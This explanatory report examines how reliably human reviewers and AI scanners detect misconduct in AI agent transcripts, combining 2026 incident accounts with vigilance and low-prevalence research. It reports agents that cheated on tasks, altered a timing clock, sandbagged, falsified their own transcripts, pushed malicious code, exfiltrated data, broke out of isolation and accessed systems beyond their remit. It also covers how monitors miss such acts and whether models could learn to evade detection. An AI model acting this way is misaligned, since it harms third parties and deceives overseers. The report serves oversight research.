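METR set the false alarm rate at 5% because its researchers could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best AI reviewers detected 87% of runs in which the agent exploited the task or ignored its constraints, and 78% of runs with signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly.

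Hit rates may be lower in real use. METR had found the natural examples of cheating through odd scores, keywords and AI classification before people confirmed them, so cheating that these methods miss is probably underrepresented. Most of the sandbagging came from agents that METR had told to misbehave, and it was often obvious. Even so, the AI reviewers missed some blatant cases. One agent altered the clock that timed its program, and the reviewer gave the run a cheating score of zero and praised its legitimate improvements.

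Missed cheating can also distort an agent's score. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model completes it half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

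| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but successful cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success and raises the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its post doesn't give the number of transcripts that people read or an estimate of how much cheating they missed.

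METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. But METR warned that if future models show much less misconduct, they may have learned to avoid detection. Reviewers therefore can't tell from a falling count of detected cheating alone whether models are behaving better or more cheating is being missed.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

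On 28 July 2026 AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The *Incident Report* explains that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then used AI scanning and expert reading to review all 122 runs of the test, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them.

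The activity had begun on 25 July, so it went on for up to three days before AISI noticed. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. It attributes the delay to this gap, not to a reader who overlooked something. A human maintainer of the open-source project caught the malicious code and refused to approve it.

METR (2026) reported in August that its staff had overlooked warning signs and failed to notice illicit use of AI model credits worth about $600,000. Staff were used to heavy usage and to error messages that turned out to mean nothing. Security analysts similarly discount an alarm that is usually false. METR's dashboard at the time also left out requests that the provider had refused because of usage limits, so even someone who checked it carefully would have missed that evidence. The credits were free, so cost did not limit usage.

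Other delays were longer. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had been involved in breaches dating back to April, though it may have detected them some time before disclosing them. OpenAI learned in August that an agent had accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier. That delay could have arisen because a reviewer was inattentive, but also because nobody opened the transcript, the log didn't record the access, or an alert waited in a queue.

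### Seventy thousand messages

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 July and 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the records over six days at OpenAI. Their remit did not include how OpenAI had detected the attack.

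Reading each message or file for 30 seconds would take

70,000 × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds ≈ 583 hours

At thirty seconds per message, one person would need 73 eight-hour days to read them all. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, or about seven seconds per message. Thirty seconds may be too little, because some messages were long strings of capitals and private abbreviations. The investigators at first thought one recurring word meant a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

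The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long. Even if each were 10,000 words, reading them at 250 words a minute would have added 867 hours. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents", using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied free.

One AI search looked for agents that had falsified parts of their own transcripts. It flagged 96 transcripts, about 7%, but missed several cases the investigators already knew about, so they treated 7% as an underestimate. Falsified records also limit what even a careful person can find, since an accurate copy of a log may still be misleading.

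### What an AI filter changes

When software decides which transcripts a person reads, the person's hit rate applies only to those transcripts. The overall hit rate is the filter's hit rate multiplied by the person's.

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain cheating. The filter's discriminability (d′) is about 2.8, as implied by METR's best result for cheating. The human reviewer recognises 80% of the cheating in the transcripts they read and takes 40 minutes to read each one.

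| Filter's false alarm rate | Transcripts passed on | Share with cheating | Cheating the person finds, of 100 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 166 | 40% | 54 | 111 hours |
| 5% | 582 | 15% | 70 | 388 hours |
| 20% | 2,077 | 5% | 78 | 1,385 hours |
| No filter | 10,000 | 1% | 80 | 6,667 hours |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the filter misses 13 of the 100 cheating runs, so even a perfect reader would find only 87. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also review transcripts the scanner didn't flag. In this example, though, a random sample of 500 of these transcripts would take 333 hours to read and would have only about an even chance of including a missed case.

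The table is calculated as if people read equally well in every row, which the low-prevalence effect makes doubtful. If the person recognised only 60% of the cheating in the unfiltered queue but 80% in the flagged transcripts, where cheating is more common, the 5% filter would raise the total found from 60 to 70, in about a seventeenth of the time. A filter improves the overall hit rate whenever its own hit rate exceeds the reader's hit rate on the unfiltered queue divided by the reader's hit rate on the flagged transcripts, which here is 60/80, or 75%.

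A filter can also change how people read. CAISI has its AI reviewers return message numbers so that people can go straight to the suspicious passage. This saves time, but a reader who stops after confirming the flagged action may miss a worse one elsewhere in the transcript. The reader may also accept the AI's explanation too easily. People who recognise 80% of cheating when they read alone may therefore not do the same when they check an AI's findings.

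### The missing experiment

None of the work above measures what share of independently confirmed problems people find when they read agent transcripts. METR's readers supplied the answers used to score AI reviewers, but nobody measured the readers' own accuracy. The experiments on permission requests and coding agents included known dangers and defects, but participants judged single commands or finished code instead of searching a long record.

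To measure the hit rate, researchers would need to know which transcripts contain a forbidden action without relying on another reader. They could have an agent carry out a forbidden action, confirm it from a separate record of file changes and network traffic, and mix that transcript with harmless ones of similar length. The actions should vary in how obvious they are and when they occur in the run. Readers would report the exact step they considered forbidden, so that a lucky guess about the whole transcript didn't count as a hit.

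Software could record which passages each reader opened and for how long, to help distinguish actions the reader never reached from those they saw and judged harmless. Half of the readers would work alone, and half would receive an AI scanner's findings. For some transcripts, the scanner would have missed the forbidden action. Both groups would need enough harmless transcripts to measure false alarms, and some transcripts should go to two readers to measure agreement.

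The time required may explain why such experiments are hard to find. If 1% of transcripts contained a signal, reviewers would have to read 32,000 to encounter the 320 or so with a signal that are needed for a reasonably precise hit rate. At 40 minutes each, that would take more than 21,000 hours. Raising the prevalence to 10% would cut this to about 2,100 hours, but reviewers would probably find a larger share of the signals. Using 1,000-word excerpts at 1% prevalence would also take about 2,100 hours, but reviewers would no longer have to search a long record or connect a renamed account with the 81 turns of waiting that followed.

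## Which findings hold across signal types

Reviewers in the nine cases look for very different things and work under different conditions. The table compares the conditions most likely to affect what they miss.

| Signal | Prevalence | Who sets the pace | Feedback | Search within an item | Agreement on what counts | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar blip or clock jump | 1 movement in 100 in the clock test | The display | Usually none | Little | High | Many laboratory experiments |
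| Weapon in a bag | Unknown; one gun reported per 116,394 screenings | The screener, with a queue waiting | On planted weapons and many false alarms | Yes | High | 29 publications pooled, mostly laboratory work |
| Planted test weapon | Chosen by the airport | The screener, with a queue waiting | After each test | Yes | Complete | Experiments with letters; screeners' ratings |
| Nodule on a chest scan | High in experiments | The radiologist | Late, if at all | Yes | Lower for faint nodules | Eye tracking of small groups |
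| Cancer on a mammogram | Under 1% | The reader | Regular audits; misses emerge later | Yes | High after a diagnosis | Trial with 1.2 million women |
| Intrusion among alerts | About 0.01% at one research centre | The analyst, with a queue waiting | Little on closed alerts | Yes, across several logs | High, with some disputes | 12 analysts judging six cases each |
| Responsive document | 0.3% to about 20% | The reviewer, with a deadline | Little | Yes | Low between readers | Rereading of samples; mock requests |
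| Error in an AI system's work | 30% or more in most experiments | The reviewer | Little on silent errors | Sometimes | High for digits, lower for rules | Experiments, one with 2,784 people |
| Forbidden action in a transcript | Unknown; 10 of 122 runs in one incident | The reviewer | Little | Yes, over hundreds of messages | Depends on the rules | Confirmed cases, but no hit rate for human readers |

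The last four rows have the least direct evidence about why people miss signals, so advice on reviewing logs, documents and transcripts comes largely from experiments with images and simple displays. Whether that advice applies depends on the conditions that produced the original result.

### Decline over time

The vigilance decrement also occurs in hearing, as in Parasuraman's experiment with tones. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, cites a 2022 study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Lui of displays that switch between senses. Greenlee's group took the results as evidence that monitoring drains mental resources that the senses share. That explanation for the decrement is disputed.

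Detection can also decline when people judge the meaning of words. Thomson and colleagues showed this online with the names of four-legged animals, and their critics Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues repeated the task in a laboratory for *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* They had 130 students switch off their phones and hand over their watches, then showed them about 46 words a minute for about 12 minutes. Hits fell and responses slowed, as they had online, but among students who also saw lures (animals without four legs), the hit rate partly recovered in the last two of the five blocks. The experiment reproduced Thomson's results on measures corrected for very low false alarm rates, but not on traditional measures. It therefore confirms the decline but doesn't settle whether people became worse at telling signals from other words.

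Gyles and colleagues found almost no decline when people monitored numbers. They asked 180 people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, and people pressed a key if the set seemed to show malicious activity. Normal numbers varied around 490 and malicious ones around 510, both with a standard deviation of 20. Someone who used only one number could reach a d′ of (510 − 490)/20, or 1. Averaging all four numbers halves the standard deviation, so the best possible d′ was 2.

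Over 12 minutes, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point, which could be chance. Lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, and people became less likely to press the key during a lapse. But they also estimated the averages more accurately, which nearly offset both changes. The standard deviation of their errors fell from 8.7 to 8.0, which raises an attentive watcher's d′ from about 1.51 to 1.56.

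The criterion stayed constant, although it usually rises during a watch. Gyles and colleagues suggest this was because the instructions included a number, 500, that people could remember in words. A written rule might keep a document reviewer's criterion constant in the same way, although few such rules are as precise as a number.

Hit rates can also fall over time in tasks that involve thought. Gyles and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with pairs of digits in which the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. Signals made up at most 2% of the pairs, compared with 20% in Gyles and colleagues' own task. In 1984 Warm and colleagues found that the hit rate fell when people looked for two digits that differed by no more than one, but gradually rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers could not reproduce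 that rise. Some supposedly cognitive tasks also used blurred or crowded characters, so people may have done worse because they had trouble seeing the characters.

These experiments also don't show whether someone who declines on one task will decline on another, because none of them compares the same people across several tasks. There is reason to doubt it, since *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* distinguishes staying ready to react quickly from continuing to sort signals from harmless events, and different tests measure the two. Hemmerich and colleagues add that the decline may be easier to see in a group than in an individual. Chance alone makes it hard to measure in one person. If a watcher with a steady hit rate of 80% sees 20 signals in each half of a session, the difference between the halves will have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage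 points. An employer who picked reviewers by their decline on a single clock test would therefore mostly be picking at random.

The decline in hit rate is harder to find in working services, and English mammogram readers showed no reliable fall. Less is known about people who read text all day. In *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020) suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that people may become more likely to download malicious software as they work through an inbox. They note that laboratory vigilance tasks are often boring and undemanding, whereas office workers may be overloaded. The studies of lawyers and transcript readers did not track hit rates over a day's work.

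### Missing what is rare

The low-prevalence effect also appears in tasks very different from baggage screening. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers third-of-a-second dashcam clips and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. Each clip vanished by itself, so nobody could miss a hazard by ending the search too soon. Sixteen people took part in each of the four experiments below.

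| What viewers received | Missed when 50% of clips had a hazard | Missed when 4% had a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict after every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No verdicts | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| A message only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| A verdict after every clip, and a key to correct answers | 18.0% | 34.1% |

When viewers were told after every clip whether they were right, they became less willing to report hazards once hazards were rare (the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99), but their ability to distinguish hazards from safe clips (d′) did not reliably change. Most of the extra misses remained when viewers could correct their answers, so hasty key presses explain few of them. Rarity had no reliable effect on viewers who got no feedback on individual clips. However, they still saw their overall accuracy every 60 clips and knew that hazards would be rare, and a modest effect could easily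 go undetected in a group of 16.

In a fifth experiment, 32 people missed 36.6% of hazards when the hazards appeared in 10% of clips and 56.9% when they appeared in 1%. The second figure is rough, because each person saw only five hazards at that rate. Half of the participants had read a warning that people tend to miss rare events. The warning made no reliable difference, which suggests that telling reviewers about the problem may not be enough to fix it.

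The effect was smaller in a study that included moving displays. Becker and colleagues had 193 people look for a T or an L among similar shapes, either in still displays or in a stream of shapes drifting across the screen. People found 48% of targets at 40% prevalence and 44% at 10%, with a similar drop for still and moving shapes. They received no feedback, so rarity can raise misses without it. False alarms did not reliably change, so it is unclear whether people were making the usual trade of fewer hits for fewer false alarms.

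Early quitting can't explain the result with moving shapes, and it also fits poorly with a second experiment, in which people looked for both letters at once. Half of the displays or stretches of the stream contained a target, but one letter was four times as common as the other. People found 41% of the common letters and 37% of the rare ones. Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises the activation threshold an item must reach before a person inspects it. This remains a proposal because they did not track eye movements.

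*The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025), a conference abstract, reports the prevalence effect for events that take time to unfold. People watched grey disks fade and brighten repeatedly, looking for one that stayed faint longer than usual. The task resembles a lifeguard's job more than a search for a letter, though even the rarer events had a probability of 25%.

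Rarity also affects comparisons between two items. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed nearly half of mismatched faces when 10% of pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when 50% were. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also miss rare fake IDs. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) points out that when most pairs match, people more often call a non-matching pair a match, an error that can implicate an innocent person.

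There is less evidence for text. Montañez and colleagues conclude from their review that people are more susceptible to deceptive emails and similar attacks when these are rare. In a study that used a scrolling list of network connections, the group with rare signals and fast entries had the lowest hit rate. The studies of legal documents and agent transcripts did not vary prevalence while keeping the material the same, so they did not measure the effect, though it is likely there too.

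### Widening the category instead

Rarity can also lead to more false alarms. In a 2018 experiment by Levari and colleagues, people saw dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and judged whether each was blue. About half of the dots were blue at first. As blue dots became rarer, people who received no feedback began to call more of the in-between dots blue. In similar tests, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more borderline research proposals when unethical ones became rare. Levari's group called this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, people lower their criterion for reporting a signal.

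*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) explains how feedback could determine which error people make. Someone who keeps answering "no" may conclude either that targets are rare or that they are saying "no" too often. With feedback after every answer, people learn which is true and become stricter about answering "yes". Without it, they may suspect they are missing targets, especially if they are unsure what counts as one. Lyu and colleagues use this distinction to group earlier results.

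| Verdict after each item | Does the reviewer know how rare signals are? | What counts as a signal | Usual result when signals are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Learns it from the verdicts | Clear or vague | More misses |
| No | Yes | Fairly clear, as in medical images | More misses |
| No | No | Vague, as with blue and purple | A wider category and more false alarms |
| No | No | Fairly clear, as with matching faces | Mixed |

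One set of experiments asked novices and medical professionals to pick out blast cells, a possible sign of leukaemia, without telling them how common these were. When participants received feedback on their answers, both groups became stricter about what they called a blast cell as blast cells became rare, though the professionals changed less. Neither group changed much without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study of skin lesions that found the same pattern. Participants in that study widened the category slightly when they had no feedback, but the change was not statistically reliable.

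Some results don't fit the table neatly. A T is easy to tell from an L, yet Cox found more false alarms when Ts were rare and people got no feedback. Becker's participants also searched for letters without feedback, but they missed more targets when targets were rare. Withholding feedback therefore usually weakens the low-prevalence effect, in line with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, but doesn't reliably reverse it.

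Earlier feedback can also affect how reviewers judge later items. In the skin lesion study, people who had received feedback while lesions were rare stayed stricter in the next block. Some of the blood cell novices also kept a strict criterion after feedback stopped, even though blast cells had become common again. Training auditors on a realistic sample, with feedback after every harmless record, might therefore leave them too reluctant to flag records when they start the job.

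Reviewers get few such answers on the job. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that feedback after every decision would be impossible in real security work, because nobody would need the screener if someone already knew the right answer. Auditors may later learn whether a transcript they flagged was a false alarm, but they hear nothing about the ones they cleared. None of the experiments above gave people feedback only on what they flagged. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback may make drivers who brake for nothing less likely to respond to real hazards.

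An experienced auditor who knows that violations are rare is most like the people in the table's second row, and will probably miss too many. The third row better describes a new auditor who has a vague rule and no idea how common violations are. Seeded items add feedback similar to the messages that drivers got only after a miss. Rarity still made those drivers miss more, but the increase was smaller than when drivers got a verdict after every clip.

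If auditors do widen the category, they can hide a real improvement. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain 100 clear violations and 500 borderline actions. The auditors flag 140 in total: 90 of the clear violations and 10% of the borderline actions. A year later, another 10,000 transcripts contain only 20 clear violations and the same number of borderline actions. The auditors flag 143, made up of 18 clear violations and 25% of the borderline actions. The total barely changes, although clear violations have fallen by four-fifths. An employer could check for this by having auditors judge the same set of old transcripts each year, mixed in with new ones.

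### What counts as unsearched in a text

A region of an X-ray image is unsearched if the radiologist's eyes never rest on it. The nearest equivalent in a text is a passage that the reader scrolls past or never opens, which software can record. An auditor who never reaches a forbidden command makes the same search error as a radiologist who never looks at a nodule.

A reviewer can look at a passage without understanding it. Montañez and colleagues describe an experiment in which typists accurately copied a written text while repeating a spoken message aloud. The typists must have taken in the written words, but the experiment didn't test whether they understood them, so it only suggests that people can read every line of a record without thinking about what it means.

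Proofreading for spelling is the reading task most like visual search, because most misspellings are visible in the word itself and a proofreader could check the sentences in any order. Proofreading for sense can require comparing sentences across pages. A sentence saying that a payment arrived in March may look correct and be wrong only because an earlier page says April. On a screen, that earlier page is out of view, so the reader has to remember it or go back.

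Many forbidden actions in a transcript are like a wrong date, which a reader can spot only by comparing it with another passage. For example, the command that renamed an account "Alex Turner" was suspicious only to a reader who remembered what the task had allowed. Kundel's three types of miss (never looking at the signal, looking at it too briefly, and misjudging it) don't cover a reader who understands both passages but fails to connect them.

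Skimming is especially risky when a reviewer can spot a violation only by comparing passages. Suppose a reader takes in 70% of a transcript's passages, chosen at random. If the violation depends on two passages, the chance of reading both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If it depends on three, the chance of reading them all is 34%. Real skimmers don't choose at random and usually read the task description at the start, which improves their chances, but they may have forgotten the description by message 144.

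A record of which passages a reader opened would therefore reveal only some of the gaps in a review. Recording whether the reader went back to the rule before clearing a doubtful action would be more informative, though that too would need testing. Code review adds another difficulty, because the evidence may not appear on the screen until the reviewer runs a test. In the coding-agent experiment, most people who missed a silent defect never ran the test that would have exposed it.

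### Conditions that matter more than the signal

The effect of rarity seems to depend more on the conditions of the task, such as feedback, than on the kind of signal. When Ts become rarer, people searching for them among Ls miss them more often if they get feedback, but raise more false alarms if they don't. With feedback, people also become stricter about reporting rare signals as different as weapons, road hazards and blood cells. The kind of signal still has some influence. In See's pooled studies of long watches, the decline in people's ability to tell signals from non-signals depended partly on whether they compared physical qualities or letters and digits.

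The evidence is strongest for feedback, because researchers have varied it while keeping the task the same. They have measured its effect for single images, short clips and letter displays, but the effect for long documents is inferred.

Expectations from earlier practice have a separate effect. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) had 48 students search a virtual burning building for explosive cylinders among harmless ones. Students who had trained with about six hazards per search and then faced about two removed more harmless cylinders than students for whom the number stayed about the same. They did so even though the researchers had correctly told them to expect fewer hazards. Students missed few hazards throughout. This suggests that auditors who train on transcripts full of violations would also flag too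 much at first, though the study didn't test this.

Whether performance declines over time can depend on how demanding the task is. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports a test in which people had to hold back a habitual response to certain items. When the task was demanding, their success rate fell from 59% in the first block to 50% in the fourth, but when it was easier, the rate stayed at about 65%. This difference was measured, but applying it to a long queue of alerts or transcripts is an inference. Greater difficulty also doesn't always lead to a decline, since hits rose in Warm's harder digit task.

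How often reviewers miss a signal also seems to depend on whether it stays in view and whether they control the pace. This is an inference from comparing the clock test with breast screening, which differ in other ways too. An experiment could test it by having some readers review transcripts at a fixed scrolling speed while others review the same transcripts at their own pace.

Planted signals help when they resemble the real ones, as researchers have measured with letters. Paavola and Moore's experiment suggests that planting something else can do harm. Borrowing an idea from lifeguarding, they had some watchers also report an occasional red flash. The gap in miss rates between common and rare events narrowed, but only because people missed more of the common ones. In transcripts, the same principle would favour planting realistic forbidden actions over obvious attention checks, but that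 is an inference.

The effect of a vague standard is also inferred. Lyu and colleagues note that no study has systematically compared rare signals with and without a clear standard, and the experiments in their table differ in other ways. A legal team could make the comparison by having two groups review the same documents, one using a loosely worded request and the other a precise one, and varying how many documents are responsive.

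The evidence that relying on memory makes people miss more signals is weakest for the tasks where memory probably matters most. In long watches, performance falls more on some tasks that require people to remember a brightness or a loudness. But no experiment described here tests whether people miss more violations when the rule is 100 messages back than when it is on the same screen. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the rule beside the forbidden action for half of the readers.
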